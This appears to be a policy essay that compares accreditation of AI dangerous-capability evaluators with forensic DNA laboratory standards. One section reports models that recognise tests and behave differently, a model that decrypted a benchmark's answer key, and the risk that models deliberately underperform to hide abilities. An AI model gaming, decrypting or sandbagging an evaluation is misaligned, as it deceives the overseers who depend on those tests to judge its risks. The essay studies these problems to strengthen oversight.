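*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) put the time horizon of the best models at around 50 minutes and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates a doubling time of about 3.6 months. On METR's newer, harder tasks, public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours.

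A quantity that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(m/d) in m months. The table applies this formula to the intervals between audits or reports.

| Interval | Growth if the horizon doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 10 times |
| 24 months | 11 times | 102 times |

DNA laboratories have an external audit every two years. At the current rate of growth, an AI evaluator on the same schedule could be testing models with time horizons about a hundred times as long at its second audit as at its first. Under the FRONTIER Act's six-month reporting cycle, horizons would grow about threefold between reports.

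The two-year figure is sensitive to small changes in the doubling time. When METR revised its tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Doubling every 109 days gives roughly hundredfold growth in the horizon over two years, while doubling every 89 days gives nearly three hundredfold. A model that can handle software tasks a hundred times as long is also not necessarily a hundred times as dangerous, for example in helping somebody make a virus.

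A test of AI capabilities can become outdated between audits. METR released its revised tasks on January 29, 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by early March the best models were solving so many of them that estimates of the models' time horizons had become very imprecise. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. On May 8, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. An accreditor that had approved the method in January would have needed to reconsider it within about three months.

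The FBI has never had to revise its standards anywhere near this quickly. It issued the originals in 1998 and 1999 and revised them in 2009, 2011, 2020 and 2025, an average of nearly seven years between editions.

Rapid DNA instruments show how slow standard-setting can delay the use of a technology. Police booking stations got their procedures three years after the Rapid DNA Act of August 2017, but laboratories waited until July 2025, almost eight years after the Act, for standards on crime-scene profiles. Police must also work with a public crime laboratory to develop procedures before they get access, according to Forensic Magazine.

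Caution was reasonable because a swab from an arrested person's cheek contains plenty of DNA from one known individual, while a crime-scene stain may contain a little DNA from several people, and the instrument may use it up. But at least seven states started their own programmes in the meantime. If regulators took eight years to write a standard for AI evaluators, developers and evaluators would also settle on their own practices first. Work on such a standard, if it came out in December 2026, would have begun in 2018, before the release of the earliest models in METR's data, which date from 2019.

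The FBI's standards specify how a laboratory must validate a testing kit without naming the kit. The FBI therefore doesn't need a new edition for every new method, and laboratories have adopted many new products under the same rules. Rapid DNA took longer to adopt because it changed who did the testing and removed human steps that the existing standards assumed. AI standards could also last for years if they covered how evaluators choose, validate and retire their tests. Lists of approved benchmarks would need to change much more often.

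### Models that recognise tests

Blind proficiency tests exist because analysts may take more care when they know someone is checking. Unlike a DNA sample, an AI model can sometimes recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness".

Many AI models can now distinguish tests from ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six models as they processed prompts of both kinds. In all six, a simple statistical tool could use that activity to tell the two kinds apart much better than chance. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of US models within a few months. In one case, an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a model's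 alignment because the model so often mentioned that it was being tested.

Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on this is mixed.

| Source | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2 | Audit transcripts in which internal signs of test awareness appeared to shape a choice | 43%, up from 32–36% for three earlier models |
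| A small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2 | How often the model took a forbidden shortcut, before and after the prompt mentioned a benchmark of agent behaviour | Fell from 34% to 7% |
| The same experiment on Claude Fable 5.1 | The same | Fell from 57% to 53% |
| OpenAI's study of six models | Whether agents responded safely to warnings and obstacles | Worse in tests than in comparable real use |

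Anthropic's figures come from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), which criticises the company for not reporting how large the effect on behaviour was, or whether it made the model look safer or less safe. The experiment on the two Fable models comes from *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026). It took a couple of days and used one test environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

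*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) found that telling agents they were in an evaluation made no significant difference to their scores. Telling them what the evaluation was for had a large effect, with the correct purpose raising scores and a wrong one lowering them. Models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly also tended to have the largest gaps between their behavior in tests and in real use.

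Other research has found little effect. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment by Knecht and colleagues in which adding remarks about being tested to the written reasoning of openly available models, or removing them, changed the answers slightly at most. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so removing the remark may not remove the recognition.

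Most of these studies concern how a model tends to behave, whereas dangerous-capability evaluations measure what it can do. The main fear in those evaluations is that a model will recognise the test and deliberately do badly, but recognising the test can also lead to an inflated score. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which web-research benchmark it was taking, then found and decrypted the answers. Its score on those questions did not measure its research skills, although decrypting the answers was itself impressive.

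Deliberate underperformance would make a negative result much less reassuring. Suppose officials think there is a 30% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and an evaluation detects the ability in 90% of the models that have it. If false positives never occur, a negative result reduces the chance to about 4%:

(0.3 × 0.1) ÷ (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7) = 0.04

Now suppose that one in five models with the ability would recognise the test and hide the ability. The evaluation would detect only 72% of dangerous models, and a negative result would reduce the chance that a model is dangerous to about 11%. Three independent negative results would reduce that chance to 0.04% if no models hid the ability, but only to about 8% if one in five did so every time. To get below 8%, evaluators would need a different kind of test.

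Evaluators can respond by making tests more like real use, or by comparing test results with records of real use, as OpenAI has begun to do. If they have access to a model's internals, they can also look for signs that it has recognized a test and try to suppress them. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently in tests. They then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. This is encouraging, but the researchers knew what they had trained the model to do.

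In *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, Cam (2026) proposes that developers remove details of specific evaluations from their training text. Only developers can do this, and Cam acknowledges that the case for it still rests heavily on intuition.

An accreditation standard could require a simple control, much as DNA analysts must run a blank with each batch. Evaluators would repeat part of every evaluation with different statements about whether it was a test and what it was for. Changing only the statement about whether it was a test would have missed the main effect in Hsu and Arnesen's study. A large difference between versions would be a reason not to trust the score, but a small one would not prove that the model had failed to recognise the test.

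### What "this model cannot do X" means

A DNA analyst who compares a bloodstain with a suspect's profile works from fixed samples. A later method may extract more information from the stain and turn an inconclusive result into a match, but the person who left the blood will not change. A statement that a model can't break into a power company is much broader, because it covers every prompt, tool and budget that anyone might use, including tools nobody has built yet.

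Repeated failures cannot prove that a model lacks an ability, though a single genuine success can prove that it has it. If a model fails all 100 independent attempts at a hacking task, its true success rate could still be about 3%. At that success rate, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

The result also depends on how hard the evaluators try. METR first runs a new model on a small set of practice tasks, chooses the software that will give it tools, and fixes faults that make the model fail for irrelevant reasons. It then runs the main tasks six times each and checks whether the model cheated or reached its token limit. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks. An evaluator that skipped the preparation could report a lower score without making any mistake in the main test.

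A model may change after a lab evaluates it. The developer might train it further, connect it to a search engine or let it work for longer on each request. If the model's weights are public, anyone can make these changes. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* therefore argues that a finding should apply only to a particular version, with its stated tools, controls, users and purpose. An evaluation of one version should not be treated as an endorsement of a developer or a whole family of models.

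DNA reports are subject to conditions, such as the maximum number of contributors for which a laboratory has validated its software. An AI evaluation lab could similarly report, "With these tools and ten attempts per task, version 4.1 solved 3 of 40 tasks." A regulator can use that result, but must judge separately whether a determined attacker could do better.

### Approving the way a lab validates new tests

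Accreditors in some fields grant a "flexible scope", which lets a laboratory add or change methods of a certain kind without asking permission each time. The accreditor instead approves the laboratory's procedure for validating those methods. The DNA scheme works partly like this, since a technical leader can approve a new kit once the required validation is complete.

Suppose an AI lab has a flexible scope for testing agents on simulated computer networks, and the best models begin to solve nearly all its tasks. Staff write 100 harder ones and ask security experts to attempt them, to check that the tasks are solvable and measure how long they take people. They then run the tasks on several models, from weak to strong, to check that the scores distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. A second person looks for shortcuts in the tasks. The technical leader approves the tasks, records the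 range of ability they can measure, and adds them to a public list. At the next visit, the accreditor's assessors pick some of the new tasks at random and repeat part of the validation.

A flexible scope would let a lab replace its tests in weeks instead of waiting for a new standard. But it would also let a lab with poor judgement approve its own bad methods. Austin's police laboratory apparently used unsound methods for about six years while it continued to pass audits. Only labs with a good record should therefore be given a flexible scope, and assessors should review new tests within months of their introduction.

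The checks in this example also do not show that a model that fails the tasks would fail in a real attack, which is the largest gap in validity. They show only that the tasks distinguish weak models from strong ones. Few labs could afford to study the link to real attacks alone, so AI evaluators could divide the work as DNA laboratories do. One organisation would validate a new method for everyone, and each lab would check that it works on its own premises. PCAST wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology to keep evaluating the validity of forensic methods. The institute's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could do the same for dangerous-capability tests, using realistic exercises that no single evaluator would have to pay for.

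### Expiry dates and model updates

A fixed expiry date would force evaluators and accreditors to repeat their reviews. Limiting growth in time horizons to a factor of g between reviews requires an interval of at most 3.6 × log₂(g) months. That is 3.6 months for a doubling, about six months for threefold growth and about a year for tenfold growth.

Accreditors could approve each test method for six months but the organisation for two years, because its record-keeping, security and conflict-of-interest rules become obsolete more slowly. A method's approval should end sooner if the best models reach a ceiling, such as solving 80% of the tasks. Otherwise, a lab could keep using a test that had stopped working in its second month. METR's 16-hour warning served much the same purpose as this ceiling.

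If approvals lasted only a short time, small evaluators would spend more of their time on applications, and overworked accreditors might start to renew methods without examining them. If several approvals lapsed together, there might be no approved test for an important danger. A lab should still be able to publish results from a method whose approval has expired, as long as it labels them clearly, because an old test can reveal a dangerous ability even when it no longer reliably rules one out.

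Expiry dates don't help when a developer changes a model the day after an evaluation. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to review their findings whenever an updated version comes into use, and to keep monitoring incidents. A full evaluation of every minor update would be impractical, so the amount of testing should depend on the size of the change, as it does for DNA software. A change to the model's tone might need an hour of automated tests, but more training in programming, a new tool or a much larger computing allowance would require a new cyber evaluation.

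Evaluators should compare an updated model with the last version they fully tested, not the version just before the update. Otherwise a developer could make ten small changes that each raised a score by 5%, for a total rise of 63%, without triggering a new evaluation. Developers would also have to report changes promptly, because an outside evaluator may not notice them. Improvements in publicly available tools need a different trigger for re-evaluation, since they can make an unchanged model more dangerous. Regular retesting of models already on the market would catch some of these cases.

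### Reports that state their limits

PCAST wanted forensic examiners to report a method's measured error rate and claim no more certainty than the studies supported. If a method gives a false positive once in 50 comparisons, an examiner should not imply greater accuracy. AI evaluators usually have no comparable error rate to report. As Barnett and Thiergart propose, they can still list the assumptions behind a negative result and the evidence for each, so that outside experts can challenge the weakest one.

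This is the cheapest of the remedies and the only one that evaluators could adopt fully today. But busy officials may read the main result and skip the conditions. An accreditor could reduce that risk by forbidding labs to use its mark on any report that says a model "cannot" do something, and by requiring the tools, number of attempts and model version to appear beside the main result.

Barnett and Thiergart suggest that regulation could stop AI development when a developer fails to justify its assumptions adequately. Since they also think that many of these assumptions can't yet be justified, strictly applying this rule could immediately halt work on the most capable models. Some people would welcome that, but an accreditor has no authority to decide how much risk society should accept.

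A regulator could adopt a narrower rule that treats positive and negative results differently. A credible positive result would be enough to require stronger safeguards, but a negative result would justify removing safeguards only if the evaluator had used a validated method within its limits, checked for signs that the model recognised the test, and examined the version that people would use. Developers would then have a reason to pay for validation studies and give evaluators better access, because they could no longer use weak evidence to justify lighter safeguards.
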